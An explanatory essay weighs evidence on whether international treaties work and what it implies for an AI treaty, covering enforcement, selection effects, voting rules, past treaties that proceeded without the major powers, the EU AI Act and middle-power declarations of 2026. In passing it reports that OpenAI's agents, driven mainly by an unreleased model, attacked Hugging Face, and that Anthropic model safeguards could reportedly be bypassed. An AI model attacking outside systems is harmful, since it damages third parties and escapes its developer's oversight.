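Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their members intended, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect. This does not prove that security treaties are useless, because, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge, some treaties in these fields have had too little rigorous study to show a benefit.

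Among treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared those with and without four mechanisms: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work* that a treaty has an enforcement mechanism if a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body.

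Of the five designs for an AI treaty, automatic triggers and expiring chip licences come closest to enforcement, while symmetric inspection is oversight. The result does not mean that an AI treaty could do without inspectors. Many human rights treaties rely on governments to report on themselves, which is much weaker oversight than counting the chips in a data centre. Penalties also depend on evidence. In the Nevada example, the council would have little to punish until inspectors had entered the warehouse or the United States had turned them away.

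The review covers only treaties with more than two members, so it leaves out the INF Treaty and New START. Penalties were also not assigned to treaties at random. If governments accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to obey, treaties with penalties will have better results even if the penalties have no effect. The team said in its published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare treaties by enforcement mechanism, so it did not choose the comparison after seeing the results. However, the plan defined enforcement more broadly, to include "naming and shaming".

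Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries also seemed to have more impact than those negotiated by hundreds, Poirier told Nautilus. This supports starting with the United States and China, as MIRI's November draft does. But Poirier suggested that small groups may succeed because their members already think alike, which is not true of the United States and China.

Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found more change than those that measured it from ratification, and studies that measured it from entry into force found no change. Hoffman and colleagues infer that negotiating and signing a treaty influence governments more than the legal duty does. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change. If so, an American signature on an AI treaty would show what the government planned to do, but would not hold a later president to that plan.

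### What states put in their treaties

Security treaties often provide for monitoring but seldom for punishment. The best evidence comes from a 2016 book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who analysed a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty register. Because the sample is random, it is not dominated by famous treaties.

| Feature | Share of agreements that have it |
|---|---|
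| Monitoring | 60% of all agreements; 89% of disarmament agreements |
| Formal punishment | Almost half of economic agreements; about one-sixth of security agreements |
| Dispute settlement | About half of all agreements |
| Right to withdraw | 70% of all agreements |
| Escape clause, which lets a member suspend a duty for a time | 19% of all agreements |

The monitoring figures are from *Monitoring provisions* (Koremenos, 2016). Her introduction, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that 63 per cent of disarmament agreements give an international organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. An AI treaty with an international inspectorate would therefore be fairly ordinary.

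The shortage of penalties is more surprising, because a state that cheats on a security treaty may gain an advantage its rivals cannot reverse. Koremenos (2016), in *Punishment provisions*, points out that many economic agreements have strong enforcement, despite the argument that a well-designed agreement doesn't need it. She argues that states sometimes leave punishment out on purpose and expect to deal with offenders informally. Koremenos (2014) contrasted the NPT, which has no punishment clause, with the coffee agreements of the 1960s, which set out penalties in great detail.

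Informal punishment suits the leading powers, which have little to fear from it. Koremenos also expects powerful states to give themselves extra votes or impose one-sided monitoring where they can. Her data therefore help predict what the United States and China would ask for, though common clauses are not necessarily effective.

Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal and compares this with the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. His period falls at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements require longer notice. But their drafters rarely had to allow for a rival that could build a data centre in four months.

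### Which organisations give members a veto

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) has similar data on the voting rules of 266 organisations. According to Forethought, about 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting.

Other things being equal, a security organisation was 48 percentage points more likely to require unanimity. Having a major power among the founders raised the chance of weighted voting by eight percentage points. Larger organisations were less likely to require unanimity. For an organisation outside security and economics with no major power among its founders, the chance of unanimity was about half with five founders, a quarter with 15 and close to zero with more than 40.

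The subject of an AI treaty favours unanimity, although majority voting would better suit a treaty with many founders. A state whose membership matters enough can also demand a veto. When bauxite producers set up an association in the 1970s, Australia was the only developed country among the founders and feared that the others would outvote it. The other founders accepted unanimity to get Australia to join.

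For each organisation, Blake and Payton recorded only the rule its founders chose for ordinary decisions in the body where all members sit. MIRI's September treaty would therefore be classified by its conference's rule, although its 15-seat council would decide on inspections. An organisation with only two members would not appear in the data. Gould (2016) notes that the data do not record consensus explicitly, even though more and more organisations use it. MIRI's November draft also uses consensus.

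Some evidence also suggests that voting rules affect what organisations do. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) reports that large economies can steer money to the partners they prefer in institutions where financial contributions buy votes, but it found no sign of this at the UN. Members of a joint AI project like Forethought's, which sells votes along with shares, would have reason to expect the same favouritism in who gets chips and models.

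### States that would have obeyed anyway

States tend to join the treaties they already intend to obey. Statisticians call this a selection problem, and it can make a useless treaty look successful.

Suppose that 50 states would respect a limit on AI training even without a treaty, and another 50 would not. A treaty attracts 45 of the willing states and five of the unwilling, and changes no state's behaviour. Ninety per cent of its members respect the limit, compared with 10 per cent of outsiders. A researcher who only compared these rates would wrongly credit the treaty with the difference of 80 percentage points. If the treaty had persuaded one of its five unwilling members to comply, the gap would be 82 points, but the treaty would have caused only two of them.

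George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that many treaties mostly require what states would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states obey most treaties even though few treaties punish offenders, and who had concluded that penalties were seldom necessary. Downs and his co-authors called an agreement deep if it required a large change in behaviour. Members of a deep agreement have more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties.

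By this measure, perfect compliance with a training ceiling would count for nothing if no developer had planned to exceed it. Compliance with past arms treaties is therefore weak evidence about whether the leading powers would comply with a treaty that stopped them from building their best models.

Political scientists have tried to measure how much of the difference selection explains. The best-known attempt concerns Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, which bars members from restricting payments for ordinary foreign trade without the IMF's approval. Members could choose when to accept this duty. China accepted it in December 1996, after several years of loosening its controls.

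Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which had accepted the IMF's Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments, even after she allowed for their economic circumstances. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that governments accepted the article when they were already prepared to comply, and that IMF staff encouraged them to wait until then. When she used a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured differences between the countries that accepted and those that did not, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing countries that looked alike before one of them accepted, and still found an effect.

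Neither method settles the dispute. Matching similar countries cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured, such as a finance minister's private plans. Von Stein's model can in principle, but only if its assumptions about why governments join are right. Researchers in this dispute also had the advantage of many countries, decades of data and a rule whose observance outsiders could check. An AI treaty would offer none of these at first.

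Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would give little information about the two states that matter most. If the treaty in the example had 50 members and only the United States and China broke it, its compliance rate would be 96 per cent.

The clearest cases of a leading power complying with a ruling are in trade. The United States lifted its steel tariffs in 2003, and China dropped its rare-earth quotas in 2015. Even if leading powers had only a one-in-four chance of complying with each ruling, two independent cases would both end in compliance one time in sixteen. These two cases are also well-known successes, not a random sample, and giving up a tariff is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a military advantage. There is even less evidence in security, since neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has ever formally found a permanent member of the Security Council in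 noncompliance.

### Public support for an AI treaty

Governments might accept stricter terms if voters wanted them. Finke considers public support for limiting AI development plausible in the United States and the United Kingdom, but notes that there is little data from most countries. The surveys he cites date from 2023 and 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Supporting a limit also does not imply supporting any of the five designs. Someone who wants slower AI development may still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or may want a limit only if China accepts one too.

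A survey experiment can separate people's opinions on the different terms of an agreement. In one published in 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of possible climate agreements with randomly varied terms, and asked which they preferred. People were more likely to support an agreement if it cost less, shared the cost fairly, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on states that missed their targets.

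Researchers could test an AI treaty in the same way by varying inspection, penalties and China's participation. If 70 per cent of people supported a treaty without foreign inspectors and 60 per cent supported the same treaty with them, the inspectors would reduce support by ten points. The answers would be less reliable than those about climate, because most people have never thought about how to inspect a data centre and have not heard politicians argue about it. Respondents could change their minds quickly during a ratification campaign.

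Public opinion would also matter differently in the United States and China. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so even majority support among American voters might not be enough. Chinese citizens do not choose the leaders who would decide on a treaty, and they may hesitate to tell a pollster that they disagree with official policy. A Chinese survey could still show which terms the government would find easy to defend at home.

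### Rehearsing an agreement

Tabletop exercises let researchers watch people bargain over agreements that do not yet exist. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that players repeatedly reached international agreements and then put them under strain. It also stresses that racing made the simulated world less stable.

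Such games are good at exposing gaps in a treaty, like the missing deadline for approving inspectors in MIRI's drafts. But the organisers based their conclusions on what they observed, and did not test different treaty rules on different groups. Players also do not risk their country's security or their own careers, so they may be more willing than real officials to cooperate or to start a war.

A more informative exercise would give some groups MIRI's September voting rules and others its November rules, then present them all with the same suspicious warehouse. It would need many groups. With ten groups under each set of rules, if inspectors got in seven times under one set and four times under the other, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if the rules made no difference.

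## Agreements that went ahead without the leading powers

Several treaties went ahead after the United States, China or both had refused them. The refusing states' later actions are more direct evidence of how they would react to an AI treaty they disliked than any average is.

### The landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 prohibits its parties from using, making, stockpiling or trading anti-personnel landmines. Canada and a group of mostly small states negotiated it outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could have blocked it. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a longer transition. The others refused, and the United States did not sign. China, Russia, India and Pakistan stayed out too.

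The United States changed its conduct without joining the convention banning anti-personnel mines, though not permanently. US forces have used almost none of these mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 President Obama adopted most of the convention's rules everywhere except Korea. President Trump reversed that policy in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. In 2024, Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the ban. The convention was not the only cause of American restraint, because Congress had already halted mine exports in 1992. China stopped exporting mines and destroyed many old ones, but kept a stockpile.

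The ban also achieved a good deal without the major powers. Its parties destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. When a party clears a minefield, the land becomes safer regardless of what the United States or Russia does.

Russia then laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and casualties passed 6,000 in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave the required six months' notice that they were leaving. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the convention does not allow. The five left because Russia, which had never joined, had become more dangerous, not because they had any complaint about the other parties. Members of an AI treaty might also leave if an outsider pulled ahead.

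### A court that can try outsiders

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The United States and China opposed its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, and have not joined. The court can still try their citizens for crimes committed on the territory of a country that has joined.

The United States worked hard to shield its citizens from the International Criminal Court. A 2002 law lets the president use all necessary means to free Americans the court is holding, and about 100 governments signed agreements not to hand Americans over to it. But the United States also found the court useful against others. In 2005 it abstained so that the Security Council could refer the atrocities in Darfur to the court, and in 2011 the United States and China voted to refer Libya.

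In 2020 the International Criminal Court's judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that could have covered American soldiers and intelligence officers. The Trump administration sanctioned the prosecutor. Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021, and later that year a new prosecutor set aside the American part of the investigation, citing limited resources. Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors.

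These sanctions freeze any property the officials have in the United States and stop Americans from doing business with them. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, said that American companies had closed his accounts and that he had trouble with banks even in Europe. An AI inspectorate that kept its evidence on an American company's servers, or paid its staff through banks that need access to dollars, would be vulnerable to the same pressure.

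The court has had some effect on other outsiders. President Putin, under a court arrest warrant since 2023, stayed away from a summit in South Africa that year because South Africa is a party to the court's treaty. But in 2024 he visited Mongolia, another party, and was not arrested. A similar risk of arrest might worry the head of an AI company, but it wouldn't stop the company from training a model.

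### Kyoto and the nuclear ban

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 per cent, rejected the protocol in 2001. Russia had 17 per cent and the other industrialised countries together had only 47 per cent, so the American refusal gave Russia a veto. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had backed its application to join the WTO.

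The Kyoto Protocol would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below the 1990 level. In 2012 American emissions were still about 5 per cent above the 1990 level, and they had fallen since 2007 mainly because of a recession and cheap natural gas. China had ratified the protocol, but as a developing country it had no limit, and its emissions overtook American ones in about 2006. Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and complained that the protocol did not cover the two largest emitters. Most countries with targets met them, some by buying credits from abroad, but world emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

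The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017, has done even less to restrain the states it was aimed at. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations or has joined since. The United States, Britain and France immediately said they would never join, and in 2020 the American government urged states that had ratified the treaty to withdraw their ratifications. By independent estimates, China has more than doubled its arsenal since the treaty's adoption, to about 600 warheads. Some banks and pension funds stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but governments kept paying those companies. Nearly all the treaty's parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, and they supplied nothing that the nuclear-armed states needed for their arsenals.

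### How the ozone treaty made staying out expensive

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals restricts trade with countries that have not joined. From 1990 parties could not import the chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them, so outsiders lost both customers and suppliers. Another ban covered imported goods that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. That ban mattered to countries like South Korea, which exported such goods and joined in 1992.

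The bans worked because the protocol's members already made up most of the market. The protocol could take effect only once its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and when it did, in January 1989, they accounted for more than four-fifths. Countries outside the protocol could still trade freely with each other, but the market among them was small.

The United States, the largest producer, needed no such pressure. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from cancer deaths avoided up to 2165, at a cost of about $21 billion. Acting alone would have cost the same and brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion, so restraint was worthwhile even if no other country followed. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, expected regulation at home and preferred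 a treaty that would also bind its foreign competitors. It was also well placed to sell substitutes. The Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0.

China and India would not join the Montreal Protocol without financial help. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to help developing countries, initially $160 million, with another $80 million if the two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

| Treaty | Major powers outside its limits | Change in their conduct |
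|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | United States, China, Russia | Less use by the United States and fewer exports; heavy Russian use from 2022 |
| ICC | United States, China, Russia | Some cooperation against third countries; American sanctions on the court |
| Kyoto Protocol | United States; China, as a party without a limit | Little that the treaty caused |
| Nuclear weapons ban | All nuclear-armed states | None in their arsenals |
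| Montreal Protocol | China, until 1991 | Joined after trade bans and an offer of money |

The American army could mostly do without landmines, so the government gave up little when it stopped using them, and concern for its reputation was enough to influence it. Reputation had no such effect on nuclear weapons policy. The ozone treaty succeeded with China because its members controlled both a market and a supply. The landmine ban and the ozone treaty also did some good before everyone had joined, so their members had a reason to continue.

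An AI treaty with partial membership could likewise reduce lesser dangers such as break-ins, but it would do little about superintelligence if American companies kept developing it. To restrain those companies, the treaty's members would need to control something the companies want, most obviously customers or chips.

### What the European market can reach

The European Union already uses its market to regulate foreign AI. Its AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world if they place general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, on the EU market. Since August 2025 these developers have had to document such models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and the developer must then also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

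In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If that company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing that market would cost it €10 billion a year, so the power to exclude a model is the stronger threat.

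The main gap concerns models that stay inside the laboratory. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, or to models for military use. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by counting a model's life from the start of its main training run, so a developer that intends to sell in Europe has to consider the risks before release. But OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so the EU's rules probably did not cover it. A company that used its best model only to speed up its own research could also fall outside the rules.

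Enforcement was still in its first months in December 2026. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks enforcement would achieve more than a new treaty. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the American government could restrain the companies now by consistently enforcing European law and the laws against hacking. He is right that enforcement would be faster, but it would depend on the American government for anything that happens only on American servers.

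Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want many more countries to set joint conditions for access to their markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They address middle powers, states with considerable economic and diplomatic weight but far less than the United States or China, and name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. These countries would admit a company's models only if the company accepted pre-release safety tests and independent audits.

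Such a coalition's main source of bargaining power is its customers. On rough figures for 2025, countries other than the United States and China produce about 57 per cent of the world's output but have only 18 per cent of its AI computing power. A condition on market access could also cover models that a company uses only internally, if it applied to the developer as well as the product. The coalition would then refuse every model from a company that kept inspectors out of its laboratories. The ozone treaty's members considered a similar measure, a ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them. They decided in 1993 that it was not feasible, because the finished goods showed no trace of how they were made. AI regulators would have the same difficulty unless the company admitted inspectors.

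A company could also refuse to sell. In 2024 Meta kept some of its newest models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. If several leading developers did this together, European businesses would soon ask their governments to relax the rules. The developers would lose revenue, but they could expect to lose less than their customers if they thought those customers would come back.

### Who can cut off whom

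A few American allies control steps in chip production that nobody else can yet take over. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the fast memory in those chips, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of several chemicals and machines used in production. Any one of these countries could in principle hold up production.

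So far they have used this position mainly against China, and largely at American request. The Netherlands has withheld ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019, and in 2023 it and Japan restricted exports of other equipment. Using the same position against the United States would be much harder, because ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, and chip factories everywhere rely on American design software and equipment. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on American weapons or troops for their defence.

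China or the United States could retaliate quickly. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, car makers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention in November. The United States has threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules it considers unfair to American companies.

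It could also withhold the models themselves. In June 2026 a government directive told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, after a report that someone could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The directive showed allies how little say they had over a service they were starting to depend on, although it was not a reprisal.

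Even a successful chip embargo on the United States would work slowly. If all new chips went to countries other than the United States and China, and those countries doubled their computing power every year, they would need two years to get from 18 points to America's 72. American developers would still have all their existing chips in the meantime, and a single government that refused to wait could end the embargo by supplying American developers with new ones. The first country to act would also face most of the retaliation, so each supplier has a reason to let another go first.

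A bargain may be more realistic. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests that allies keep supplying chips in return for access to the best American models. The post assumes that the United States needs its allies to beat China. It acknowledges that the United States might break the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them, so it proposes giving the allies kill switches for American data centres. The deal would protect the allies' access, but it would not slow American developers, and it assumes that the race with China continues.

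### The declarations of autumn 2026

By the end of 2026, middle powers had talked more than they had negotiated. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal at the United Nations, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

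Twenty-two leaders, representing twenty states and the European Commission, signed the call at its launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By late October, according to PYMNTS, the number of signatories had passed 30. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call neither creates an agency nor names the thresholds. Of the four main chip-supplying economies, only the Netherlands was among the first signatories.

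The United States and China did not sign. The day after the launch, Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). This continued an earlier policy, as the United States had refused to sign a much vaguer statement in February 2025 (Katz, 2025, *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*). China did sign that statement, but gave up little by doing so because it set no limits.

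Britain, France and India were also missing from the September launch. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some absentees may have wanted to lead their own initiative. The British prime minister preferred to work through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still describes the call as a possible sign that middle powers are building the means to coordinate.

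France produced its own text seven weeks later. On 9 November President Macron brought about 50 leaders, executives and researchers together, some of them by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) gives the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office:

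- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- **Civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting. Global News counted Japan among the states that endorsed the text, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. The list of participants included no official EU representative, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, although the EU has the strongest legal powers of any government likely to support the text.

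ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) has the fullest account of the promises. Developers would publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories would publish non-sensitive test results in a common format and improve early warning of serious incidents. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help governments learn about models that are never released.

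None of this is legally binding. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable and no sanctions in the French announcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. The Paris Call may be most useful because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it while their own government did not. If the six states later made these promises a condition of sale, the companies would find it awkward to object to rules they had already accepted.

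Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, which would provide a firmer legal basis. Biometric Update reports that Singapore's foreign minister would begin with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports because states do not trust one another. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. Such a convention could become stronger over time, but the United States and China could join it and still refuse any later limits.

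### A treaty or a laboratory of their own

In November 2025, Andrea Miotti, who had worked on the 2023 compute cap, and three co-authors proposed a more demanding treaty plan for middle powers. A coalition would ban the development of superintelligence among its members, verify the ban, and restrict trade with states that stayed out. The pressure on those states would grow as more countries joined, as it did under the ozone treaty. As a last resort, the members would treat an outsider's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their security and act against it together. The plan is hardest to carry out early on, when the coalition is small and the United States can penalize each member far more than the coalition can penalize the United States.

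Other proposals would give middle powers their own frontier models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) advises them to pool computing power, data and talent, share the early stages of training, and bet on approaches that do not require matching American spending. It identifies a market among companies in high-value industries for reliable AI that they could control. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) lists the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the paper's authors, along with institutions in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Without such a partnership, according to Uppsala University (2026), these countries must either depend on foreign models that their owners can withhold or use less AI and fall behind.

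A joint laboratory of this kind would help a treaty only indirectly, by giving governments a tolerable model of their own so that they could more credibly threaten to exclude an American one. The main obstacle is cost. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, puts it at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. Canada's new $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian AI company Cohere is less than half of 1 per cent of that.

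### Most of the capability is outside

The obvious objection to a treaty without the leading powers is that it would restrain the wrong states. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power and released 73 advanced models in 2024, while all other countries released 13, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. Had every other country stopped, about 85 per cent of that year's models would still have appeared. A policy adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* said that if the Canadian prime minister called for a pause, "nothing would happen", but saw this as a reason to build a coalition.

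Leicht draws the opposite conclusion in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He thinks safety advocates in middle powers should turn from global governance to their own national interests. A forum post summarising his case, *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, reports that he considers trying to influence how others develop AI a long shot and now actively harmful. Advocates who gave it up could help their countries use AI well. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more hopeful about acting together, but its aim is to preserve a choice between American and Chinese technology, not to limit either.

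Leicht's argument is strong against a training ceiling that binds only middle powers, but less convincing against conditions on sales. American companies already comply with many European rules to sell in Europe, whatever their government thinks of those rules. Such conditions would also protect the coalition's own citizens, even if they had no effect in California.

The ozone treaty also contains a rule that might suit a government as hostile to international bodies as Trump's. Under Article 4 of the protocol, a state that had not joined could be exempted from the trade bans if it supplied data showing that it kept to the limits and the parties agreed that it did. An AI coalition could similarly let an American developer keep its customers if the company or its government allowed independent inspectors to confirm that the developer followed the coalition's rules. The United States would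 not have to ratify anything or accept the authority of a council, but it would have to let the inspectors in, and a president could forbid that.
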